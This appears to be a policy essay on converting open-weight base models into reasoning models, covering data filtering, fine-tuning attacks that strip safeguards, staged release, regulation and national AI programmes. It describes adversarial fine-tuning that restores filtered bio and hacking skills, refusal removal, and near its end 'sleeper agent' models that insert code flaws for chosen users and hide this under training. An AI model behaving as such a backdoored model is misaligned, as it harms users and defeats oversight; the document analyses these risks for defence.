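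Refusals matter more for people who have no plan and make no special effort. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to hurt somebody may give up after a refusal, and so may a user of a company's product who would never think to look for a modified model. For these people, an official reasoning model that refuses could be safer than a hobbyist's conversion of the same base. If a developer publishes only the base model, it is up to each converter to add the 50 examples. The s1 team, whose aim was to study reasoning, did not add them.

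## Safeguards and rules before and after reasoning training

A raw base model has no trained refusals, and people who train one to reason can choose not to add them. The base model's developer can limit misuse by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, or by assessing before release what the model could do after further training and withholding the weights if that would be too dangerous. Removing knowledge from a trained model has not worked well so far. Tse and colleagues cite research that defeated the leading removal methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

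### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained without dangerous material still lacks that knowledge after an attacker trains it further. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary data for one model and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for the others.

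To find that text, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched every training document for the terms and flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those used in mid-training. For the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document. This also removed a lot of harmless text, since ordinary health advice mentions pathogens too. For a milder version, they used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless documents among those flagged in mid-training, which roughly halved the share removed at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

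The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the filtered models could not see the answer options, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge scores did not noticeably drop.

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the sensitive documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

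In absolute terms the attack was small. It used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about nine hours for that, which would cost less than $20 at $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering would stop most individuals but do little to stop a state with its own biologists.

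Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had a certain paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal state when a forbidden topic comes up, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

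### Whether filtering survives conversion

O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to reason, or even to follow instructions, so their results don't directly show what reasoning training would do. The closest evidence is a test in which they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models did not regain the biology knowledge that filtering had kept from them, whereas circuit breaking on its own quickly stopped working. Filtering should also remain effective after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, since that training doesn't supply any biology either.

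Distillation is riskier because the traces come from another model. If nobody filtered the teacher's data, its traces on biology could contain just the kind of material that the filter removed, and the converter would get it without paying experts. (Someone with such a teacher could often use it directly and ignore the filtered model. The danger is greater when the filtered model is the stronger of the two.)

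A reasoning model might also deduce the information that the filter removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy statement from an American AI company, treats this as an open question. The company hypothesizes that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, such as which reagent works under which conditions. That seems plausible for today's models, and it fits the finding that longer thinking hardly helps with purely factual questions. It offers much less reassurance about hacking, because a model can study the target program directly.

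Access to documents is the most serious problem, because reasoning models are good at searching for information and using it over many steps. When the study first appeared in August 2025, Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Its other lead author, O'Brien, has since become more pessimistic, and worried on LessWrong (2026) that the paper had been too optimistic and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. The paper had played down search tools because a person with such a tool could look things up without a model. O'Brien later thought this reasoning reflected the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien already knows how to program, yet gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. A trained biologist with the right papers might likewise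 gain a lot from an agent that never saw those papers in training.

Casper's later work is also more cautious. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but works less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as writing abusive text. They also note that OpenAI found its filtering ineffective when it tested gpt-oss. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may need stricter filtering, since they can learn more from the few documents that the filter misses.

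### Moonshot AI's attempt with hacking

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because software engineers use much of the same knowledge as hackers. Moonshot AI tried filtering out hacking material with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published figures for the model with and without the filter. According to the company's account, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept general programming material.

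The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model chooses. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3, the model both versions started from, scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

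Further training added 57.5 points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Either general programming practice accounts for most of the improvement, or the filter missed a lot of relevant material. K3 had presumably also learned plenty about security in pretraining, which Moonshot AI could no longer change.

An attacker can make up for the lost points by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the score after three attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. That gives p ≈ 54% for the model trained with security tasks and p ≈ 43% for the released model, which would overtake the other's three-attempt score on its fifth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model would probably need more than five attempts, and it may never solve some tasks. A well-resourced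 group could also put security tasks back into the training.

O'Brien thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot AI of "safetywashing", because the filter's effect looked weak and the headlines left that out. The released model scored 81.0%, far above K3, which supports the criticism of the filter. Still, the company made the weakness visible by publishing both scores, and other developers who say they filter their data could do the same.

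### Testing what a base model can become

A developer that can't rely on filtering can turn its base model into a reasoning model before release and test the result. It would train the model on reasoning traces from the strongest open model, then use reinforcement learning on tasks from the dangerous field that a program can check, such as triggering bugs. For testing, it would give the model a browser and other tools, along with relevant documents if it had filtered the training data. It would test the model on single steps as well as whole tasks.

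As R1's costs show, anyone who can pay to pretrain a model can also afford to turn it into a reasoning model. Building realistic tasks in a dangerous field would probably take more money and time than the reasoning training itself.

Several organisations recommend something similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls it crucial to measure a model's worst-case abilities after adversarial fine-tuning. Its researchers rated data filtering and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important measures available. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests necessary before an open release. They also want developers to consider everything else a user might do to the weights, including merging them with another model's.

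None of the developers discussed here has published a test in which it turned a base model into a reasoning model in order to decide whether to release the base model. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss began with a model that could already reason. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking. The altered models did about as well as existing open ones. This tested the effect of removing refusals, which is a much smaller change than turning a base model into a reasoning model.

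Some developers don't need extra training to assess their base models. DeepSeek published V4's base and finished versions together, so any test of the finished model also showed part of what the base could become. Omitting this assessment matters most when the base model comes out first, as Kimi K2's did.

Even a careful conversion test gives only a minimum estimate of a model's ability, and Moonshot AI's figures suggest how far below the true level it can be. K3 was already a finished reasoning model, yet about three months of further training without the filter raised its score on the company's exploit test from 33% to 90.5%. A developer that sets a limit for dangerous ability should therefore leave a wide margin below it. Tse and colleagues also want lower limits for open models than for closed ones, though mainly because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor how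 they use it. Neither argument establishes how large the margin should be, and a 57-point margin would rule out almost any capable model.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can learn more, and give defenders time, if they widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes to start with monitored access for a limited group, then open the service to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports it. The company also offers an intermediate stage it calls hosted fine-tuning, in which outsiders train the model with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can see what they do and close their accounts.

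Hosted fine-tuning would suit base models particularly well. Researchers could try many ways of turning a new base model into a reasoning model, and the developer would learn how strong the results were while it could still decide not to release the weights. However, people who can fine-tune a model can misuse it more seriously than people who can only ask it questions.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because it could be misused. Selected security partners tested it first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights last. This gave the partners a head start on finding flaws in their own systems, but did not make the published weights less capable.

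Stages can also be very short. Moonshot AI launched K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3's hacking ability in between, but eleven days leaves little time to convert or retrain such a large model, and even less for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

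### Rules for the base model and rules for the conversion

A rule can make the developer of the base model responsible for what others may turn it into, or it can apply to whoever converts it. European Union law partly takes the second approach. The EU's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

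A third of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours is about 929,000 hours, or $1.9 million at $2 an hour. An outsider who repeated R1's conversion would use 147,000 hours, about 5%, and could do it six times before reaching the threshold. Everything after pretraining for Olmo 3's large reasoning model came to roughly 16% of the cost of pretraining, and reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro to perhaps 9–21%. These would fall below the threshold as well. (DeepSeek made both V3 and R1, so the rule for modifiers would not decide its own responsibilities.)

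The threshold sensibly spares the many small businesses that adapt a model to their customers or language. But it measures computing, and conversion can change a model a great deal with very little computing. According to Tse and colleagues, the underlying principle in the EU's code of practice is that a modifier becomes a provider after significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most people would call R1-Zero's gain in competition mathematics a significant change in capability. Since the threshold is only indicative, a regulator could in principle treat such a conversion as a new model, but a converter who looks only at the threshold would conclude that the duties don't apply.

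Lowering the threshold to, say, 3% would cover a conversion like R1's, but also a lot of harmless work. It still wouldn't cover training on a few thousand traces, which uses almost no compute, and criminals would ignore the rule.

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai reserves unrestricted release for cases where the risk is acceptable from both the base model and its likely modifications, including versions without safeguards. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to retest a model whenever they materially change its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Under that rule, Moonshot AI could not have relied on K3's assessment when it released K3.1 Pro.

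Re-testing works well when the same company makes both the base and reasoning versions, because it can still withhold the reasoning version. It helps much less when outsiders do the conversion. If someone else's new training method makes an old base model dangerous, the developer can warn people but can't withdraw the weights. Tse and colleagues want people who modify models to have their own review processes, and acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm. The framework is also voluntary.

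| Rule or policy | What it examines | Does it cover an outsider's R1-style conversion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | Modifications above a third of the original training compute | Probably not |
| Tse and colleagues | The released model, likely modifications, and later changes to training | Yes, but it is voluntary |
| Thinking Machines | Whether the company's own release adds risk beyond existing open models | Only if the company tests for it beforehand |
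| Moonshot AI's aim for hacking | Whether its own open weights go beyond the existing frontier | Only if the company tests for it beforehand |

### Developers' marginal-risk clauses

Thinking Machines and Moonshot AI both judge a release by what it adds to existing models, but they use different baselines. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling was so easy to customise, or handled images and sound so well, that it would make existing abilities easier to misuse, even if it had no new dangerous ones. The company expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

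*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot AI's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check old software that rarely gets a security review.

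The closed baseline allows much more than the open baseline. An open model can pass if it only matches the best closed model from a few months earlier, even if it is far ahead of every other open model. Its release would still give attackers something new, because the developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban accounts. The open baseline would account for this difference, although each new open release raises that baseline.

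Tse and colleagues also compare models with the most capable closed models, but they use the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, equally capable models would get standard tests, and much less capable models would get only a simplified evaluation. How any of these policies would treat a base model depends on whether the developer tests the model as released or a reasoning version made from it.

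## Reasoning models built on another country's base model

Several organisations have built reasoning models or coding agents on open models from abroad. In the best-documented case, a university in Abu Dhabi trained a Chinese base model with 32 billion parameters to reason, and the result beat the Chinese developer's own reasoning version in mathematics. An Indian startup tried something similar with a French base model with 24 billion parameters, but its model fell well short of the French company's version. Two American companies, Cursor and Perplexity, started from much larger Chinese models that already had a good deal of post-training. None of the four appears to have published what its training cost.

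### K2 Think and Qwen

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe the Abu Dhabi project, which they carried out at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). MBZUAI later made K2-Horizon. They chose Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as their base model because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning. Everything else they needed for training was also public. They trained the model on a downloadable set of reasoning traces, then ran GRPO on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, covering mathematics, programming, science, logic and two other areas.

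Most of the improvement came from supervised training on the traces, which alone brought the model to about 79.3% on the 2024 AIME. That is about the same as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba had built on the same base and released about six months earlier. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 86.3%.

When the finished K2 Think system answers, another model drafts a plan and a separate model picks the best of three answers. These added steps raise the headline scores above what the training alone would achieve, so the table also gives the scores without them.

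| Test | K2 Think, one answer and no plan | K2 Think, full system | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 79.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.5 | 73.8 | 51.5 |
| Omni-MATH, hardest problems | 56.7 | 60.7 | 46.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Not reported | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Not reported | 71.1 | 66.2 |

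Even without the extra steps, the model averages 63.6% over all the mathematics problems, compared with 53.7% for QwQ-32B. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a newer Alibaba model with seven times as many parameters, averages 63.0%. In programming, the full system scores slightly lower than QwQ-32B.

Some of the lead in mathematics may not be real, because the first version may have trained on some of the problems in the table. MBZUAI listed removing problems that overlap with the tests among its improvements to the practice set for the next version.

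K2 Think also came out about a year after its base model. By then its makers could use public traces and methods that hardly existed when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. When they skipped the traces and ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, its AIME score rose by nearly 40 points but ended well below the score of the model trained on traces. So K2 Think is good evidence that outsiders can match the original developer once somebody has published good reasoning traces, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so when the base model was new.

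K2 Think refuses harmful requests inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues tested it on samples of 100 prompts. It behaved safely on 95–99% of prompts in four sets of harmful requests, but on only 56% in HarmBench, another such set, and 47% in a set of requests for help with cyberattacks. The team published the weights along with these results.

### Sarvam-M and Mistral

Sarvam-M is a rare example of an outside developer releasing a reasoning version of a base model before the model's own developer did. The Indian government had chosen Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a national language model, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI Launches 24B Parameter Open-Source LLM for Indian Languages* (2025). Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M before that model. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* page lists Mistral Small 3.1 as its base and 23 May 2025 as its release date. The French company Mistral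 had published Mistral Small 3.1 in March and released its own reasoning version, Magistral Small, in June.

Sarvam-M was clearly weaker at general reasoning than Mistral's own model, Magistral Small, which came out a few weeks later. Sarvam-M scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while *Magistral* (2025) reports 68.2% on GPQA for Mistral's model. On LiveCodeBench, Sarvam-M scored 44%, while Magistral Small scored 55.8% on one edition and 47.4% on a later one. Sarvam AI does not state which edition it used.

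Mistral used a larger reasoning model, Magistral Medium, to write reasoning traces for training the small one, and released only the small one's weights. But access to this unreleased teacher explains only part of the gap. When Mistral trained the small model with reinforcement learning alone, it scored 65.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 70.7% for the version that also learned from the teacher. The version trained without the teacher did slightly better on GPQA.

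Differences in the reinforcement learning probably matter more. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and used an earlier reasoning model to select the 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. Sarvam AI also selected problems by difficulty, but much of its mathematics training used two older collections, one of them a set of school word problems that Mistral Small could already solve 92% of the time. On programming tasks, Sarvam AI gave partial credit for passing some of the tests and found this very effective. Mistral tried partial credit but dropped it because the model scored about two points lower on LiveCodeBench.

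Sarvam AI also wanted its model to reason well in Indian languages. According to *Sarvam-M*, the company translated about a third of its training examples into ten of these languages. The model's score on school mathematics problems in Indian languages written with Roman letters rose from 44% to 82%. Mistral tested its models in six other languages, none of them Indian, so Sarvam-M may well have been the better of the two for an Indian user.

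### Composer and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor calls K2.5 a base model, but the version it compares Composer with could already work as an agent. The project therefore shows how much an outside company can improve a strong open model, and reveals little about turning a raw base model into a reasoning model.

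The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. Cursor picked K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's code. It then continued pretraining on mostly code and ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks in the software its customers use. That took graphics chips in three regions and a system that can run hundreds of thousands of test machines per cluster.

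On Cursor's own test, the score rose from 36.0 for K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. The test favours Composer, since Cursor drew the tasks from its engineers' work and trained the model with the same tools. Public tests show a smaller difference. The scores below are each company's own. The Composer 2.5 figures come from Cursor's *Composer* page, and the Kimi K2.6 figures come from NVIDIA.

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software) | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) |
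| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 79.8 | 69.3 |

Moonshot AI's next model beat Composer 2 on both tests but then lost to Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the older K2.5. Differences of a few points may come from the test software, because K2.5 scored only 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor ran the test. Still, Cursor can at least keep up with Moonshot AI in programming, the only field Cursor trains for.

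Cursor also found that reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the best score across several attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that the best score fell in smaller models when they allowed many attempts. Cursor's training apparently did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, although the test did not start from a raw base model.

This success took a lot of compute. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. These figures include continued pretraining, so they don't show that reinforcement learning alone took more compute than pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* comes closest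 to claiming this, reporting more compute for post-training than for pretraining, but it describes an earlier model whose base Cursor did not name.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the price. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot AI made K2.5 by training Kimi K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, that took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

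If this was the base model's quarter of the total, Cursor's three quarters came to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the pretraining of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Under the same chip and price assumptions as for that model, Cursor would have spent $14 million to $32 million, roughly 50 to 100 times the published cost of turning V3 into R1. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation leaves out Kimi K2's original pretraining, or lower, because Cursor used newer chips and faster, less precise arithmetic.

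Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. A developer noticed an internal name that referred to K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. Months earlier, Willison recounts, a Cursor researcher had avoided saying whether the first Composer used an open model. Cursor later named the base and explained its method in detail, but it offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company has not disclosed its additional training data. Because companies that keep their weights private can also choose not to disclose the base model, a count of publicly known conversions probably misses some.

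### What builders inherit

Someone who builds on another organisation's model also inherits behaviour they may not want. Perplexity, an American search company, took DeepSeek's finished R1 and trained it to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, calling the result R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports that the model answered such questions while reasoning as well as the original.

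The correction held up less well in a smaller model from the same project. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for subjects that Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter version would refuse to discuss. They found no sign of the censorship at full precision, but refusals in line with Chinese Communist Party positions returned when they stored the model's weights at 8 bits each, a common way to save memory. Perhaps the retraining had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding them undid part of the change. A builder who tests only the full-precision model could miss such problems in the compressed copies that many people run.

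A model can also pick up unwanted content from another model that writes its training examples. Sarvam AI started from a French model but used R1 to write answers, because R1 wrote the best answers in Indian languages. One prompt asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 US midterm elections and redrawn voting districts in their favour. R1 answered that China does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Sarvam AI flagged about 0.5% of its examples for political or cultural bias and replaced the answers, partly with the help of R1 1776. People found these biases because they knew roughly what to look for. A hidden tendency to write insecure code, for example, would be harder to notice.

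Some inherited features are almost impossible to change. Mistral Small splits Indian-language text into many short tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run in those languages. Sarvam AI tried adding tokens for Indian languages, but the model lost much of its knowledge and did not regain it even after extensive further training. The company also tried switching to another model's set of tokens, which did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It concluded that it needed to pretrain a model from scratch.

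### Dependence on the next release

A builder can keep using a base model it has downloaded under a permissive licence, such as Mistral Small's Apache 2.0, but the original developer decides whether to publish the next one and on what terms. The leading open-weight developers other than DeepSeek may already have stopped publishing their flagship base models. If so, outsiders can still start from finished models, as Cursor did, but with less control over what those models have already learned.

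Cursor also relied on a commercial arrangement to use K2.5, which Moonshot AI described as an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fireworks ran the model while it generated attempts during reinforcement learning, so Cursor depended on a second supplier for part of the training.

For Cursor, Sarvam AI and MBZUAI, borrowing a base model seems to have been a quick way to get started and learn the methods. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. Sarvam AI calls Sarvam-M a "legacy model" and directs users to newer models with 30 and 105 billion parameters. MBZUAI replaced Qwen with its own base model within five months of K2 Think's release.

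### Training on Chinese chips

Builders also need hardware, and most of the conversions with published costs used Nvidia chips. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute instead trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. This was Chinese work on a Chinese model, so it isn't evidence about building on another country's model, but it is relevant to whether a group without Nvidia chips could retrain a very large model.

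According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team's report, publicly available software used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed on the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. The team raised this to 34.22% after extensive engineering, near the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. The team then trained V4-Pro on planning and scheduling problems, which raised the model's average score on four such tests from 70.16% to 77.33%.

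The team used further pretraining and supervised training but no reinforcement learning. It had to rewrite much of the low-level software, which few groups could do. A capable state could probably retrain the largest open models without American chips, but the experiment does not show how well the chips it used would handle the millions of long attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

### Programmes that start from scratch

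Some governments do not accept a model built on someone else's base model. South Korea announced a national competition in June 2025 to build what it calls an independent AI foundation model, and five groups of companies entered. The science ministry defines an independent model as one that a team trains from start to finish with its own architecture, data and methods (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Teams may use open-source tools. If they use an open-source model, they must reset its weights and retrain them on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily.

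In January 2026, the ministry removed Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, for breaking this rule. Naver's model used unchanged weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made very little use of Qwen's. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. VentureSquare reports that Naver had scored very well on performance, so the programme lost one of its stronger teams because of the rule.

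The boundary was hard to draw for others too. Critics pointed out similarities between SK Telecom's model and one of DeepSeek's. The company answered that these concerned the code for running the model, not how it had trained the weights, according to Digital Today. Evaluators also raised questions about a third team, Upstage. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that SK Telecom and Upstage both advanced along with LG AI Research, which came first overall, and that the ministry planned to add another team.

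Sarvam-M, Composer 2 and the first version of K2 Think would all have failed South Korea's rule, no matter how much training their makers had added. Switzerland's Apertus and Japan's LLM-jp projects also train their models from scratch.

The United Arab Emirates has now built reasoning models on both a foreign base model and its own. In January 2026, MBZUAI released a second K2 Think, with 70 billion parameters, built on its own K2-V2 model. Before the extra reasoning training, K2-V2 already performed nearly as well as the first K2 Think. About 250 steps of reinforcement learning then raised its score on an independent index of general ability by four points. The new version is also better at refusing, and turned down 89.5% of requests to write exploits.

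MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign", meaning that the university controls every stage from pretraining onwards. That is true of the weights, and the university no longer depends on Alibaba's next release. But the practice problems include science questions from a dataset published by Nvidia, and the American chip company Cerebras announced the model jointly with MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. A country that trains its own base model can still depend on foreign companies for data and chips.

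## What a country gains from an open reasoning model of its own

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates want their own models so that they depend less on foreign ones. US companies already lead with closed models, but the US government also wants other countries to build on American AI. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it called for the country to have "leading open models founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

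Supporters of national open models claim five main benefits for the country that publishes one: influence abroad, a secure supply of models, control over the model's values, better research, and stronger defences against attackers. But a country might get some of these without an open reasoning model of its own, by publishing only a base model or by converting a foreign base model into a reasoning model at home.

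### Influence through adoption

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, shortly after the plan came out, it argued that open models could extend US influence. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says that offering the models to governments supports "the global buildout of AI on US-led rails". OpenAI hoped the models would encourage "swing states" to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". The company also has a commercial interest, since a government that starts with a free model may later pay for a better one.

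OpenAI also had a reason to keep its free models modest. Months earlier, Lambert had guessed in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* that OpenAI would publish a reasoning model of about 30 billion parameters, too small to compete with the models it sells, and perhaps without its base model. OpenAI published one model smaller than that and one larger, both without their base models.

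A base model can bring considerable influence on its own. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes 50 language-model projects that governments outside the US and China were backing in January 2026. Forty had disclosed their method: 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and four did both. The projects listed 36 starting models, nearly two thirds of them American. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. The Qwen projects include K2 Think, the UAE's flagship, which started from a plain base model.

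National projects have staff who can train a base model further, but download counts for DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest that most other users don't. A country that wants ordinary businesses abroad to use its AI therefore has to publish a finished model.

A country gains much less influence when it builds its reasoning model from a foreign base model. The data behind the Consensus Drift article lists K2 Think as a Qwen project, and an American company that built on a Chinese base would have trouble presenting the result as "US-led rails".

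How much power a country gains from wide adoption of its models depends on how hard it is to switch to another model. OpenAI describes a network effect, in which each developer's improvements make the same tools more useful to everyone else. But *Open Weight Durability*, a September 2026 essay, says most open models now work with the same software, so users can easily swap one for another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that replacing a model can take months. Both the hope for American influence and the fear of Chinese influence depend on switching being hard. If it is easy, neither country gains much lasting power from having a popular model.

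### Security of supply

A US intervention in June 2026 gave other governments a good reason to want models that nobody can switch off. On 12 June, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Both models then went down worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the US government had shown that it has a "kill switch", and that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi would choose models without one.

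A downloaded model has no such switch, whichever country it comes from. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that this makes Chinese open models attractive to countries worried about their sovereignty. So for the current generation, a foreign base model that a country has already downloaded and converted is as secure as a domestic one.

The difference appears when that model becomes obsolete. Meta's AI chief said that its Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. Consensus Drift concludes that the supply of starting models for national projects may be tightening. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

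Lasting security comes from being able to pretrain a base model and convert it into a reasoning model. A country that can do this doesn't strictly need to publish anything, since it can run a closed model on its own computers. Publishing mainly protects users from losing access because of a decision made in their own country. American customers lost Fable 5 too, and an open model would have kept working. A large company could get the same protection from an open base model after spending a few months converting it, but a hospital or a small firm would need the finished reasoning model.

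### Values and censorship

Foreign models can be politically slanted. When R1 came out, people who ran it themselves disagreed about how much of China's censorship was in the weights. Zvi collected reports from users whose copies discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre freely, and from one who got "tons of refusals" from the smaller distilled models. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* found less censorship in the downloadable model than in DeepSeek's own service, and more in Qwen.

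Sabotage is harder to rule out. The same article describes "sleeper agents", models that usually write secure code but insert flaws for particular users. Safety testing often misses this behaviour, and trying to train it away can teach the model to hide it better. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, worries that widely used Chinese systems spread security weaknesses and Communist Party ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

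Turning a foreign base model into a reasoning model at home solves part of the problem, because whoever does the training decides what the model will refuse to discuss. But the base model's pretraining data can also be slanted, and the developer could plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining. Perplexity's attempt to retrain R1 shows that retraining is an uncertain way to correct a model.

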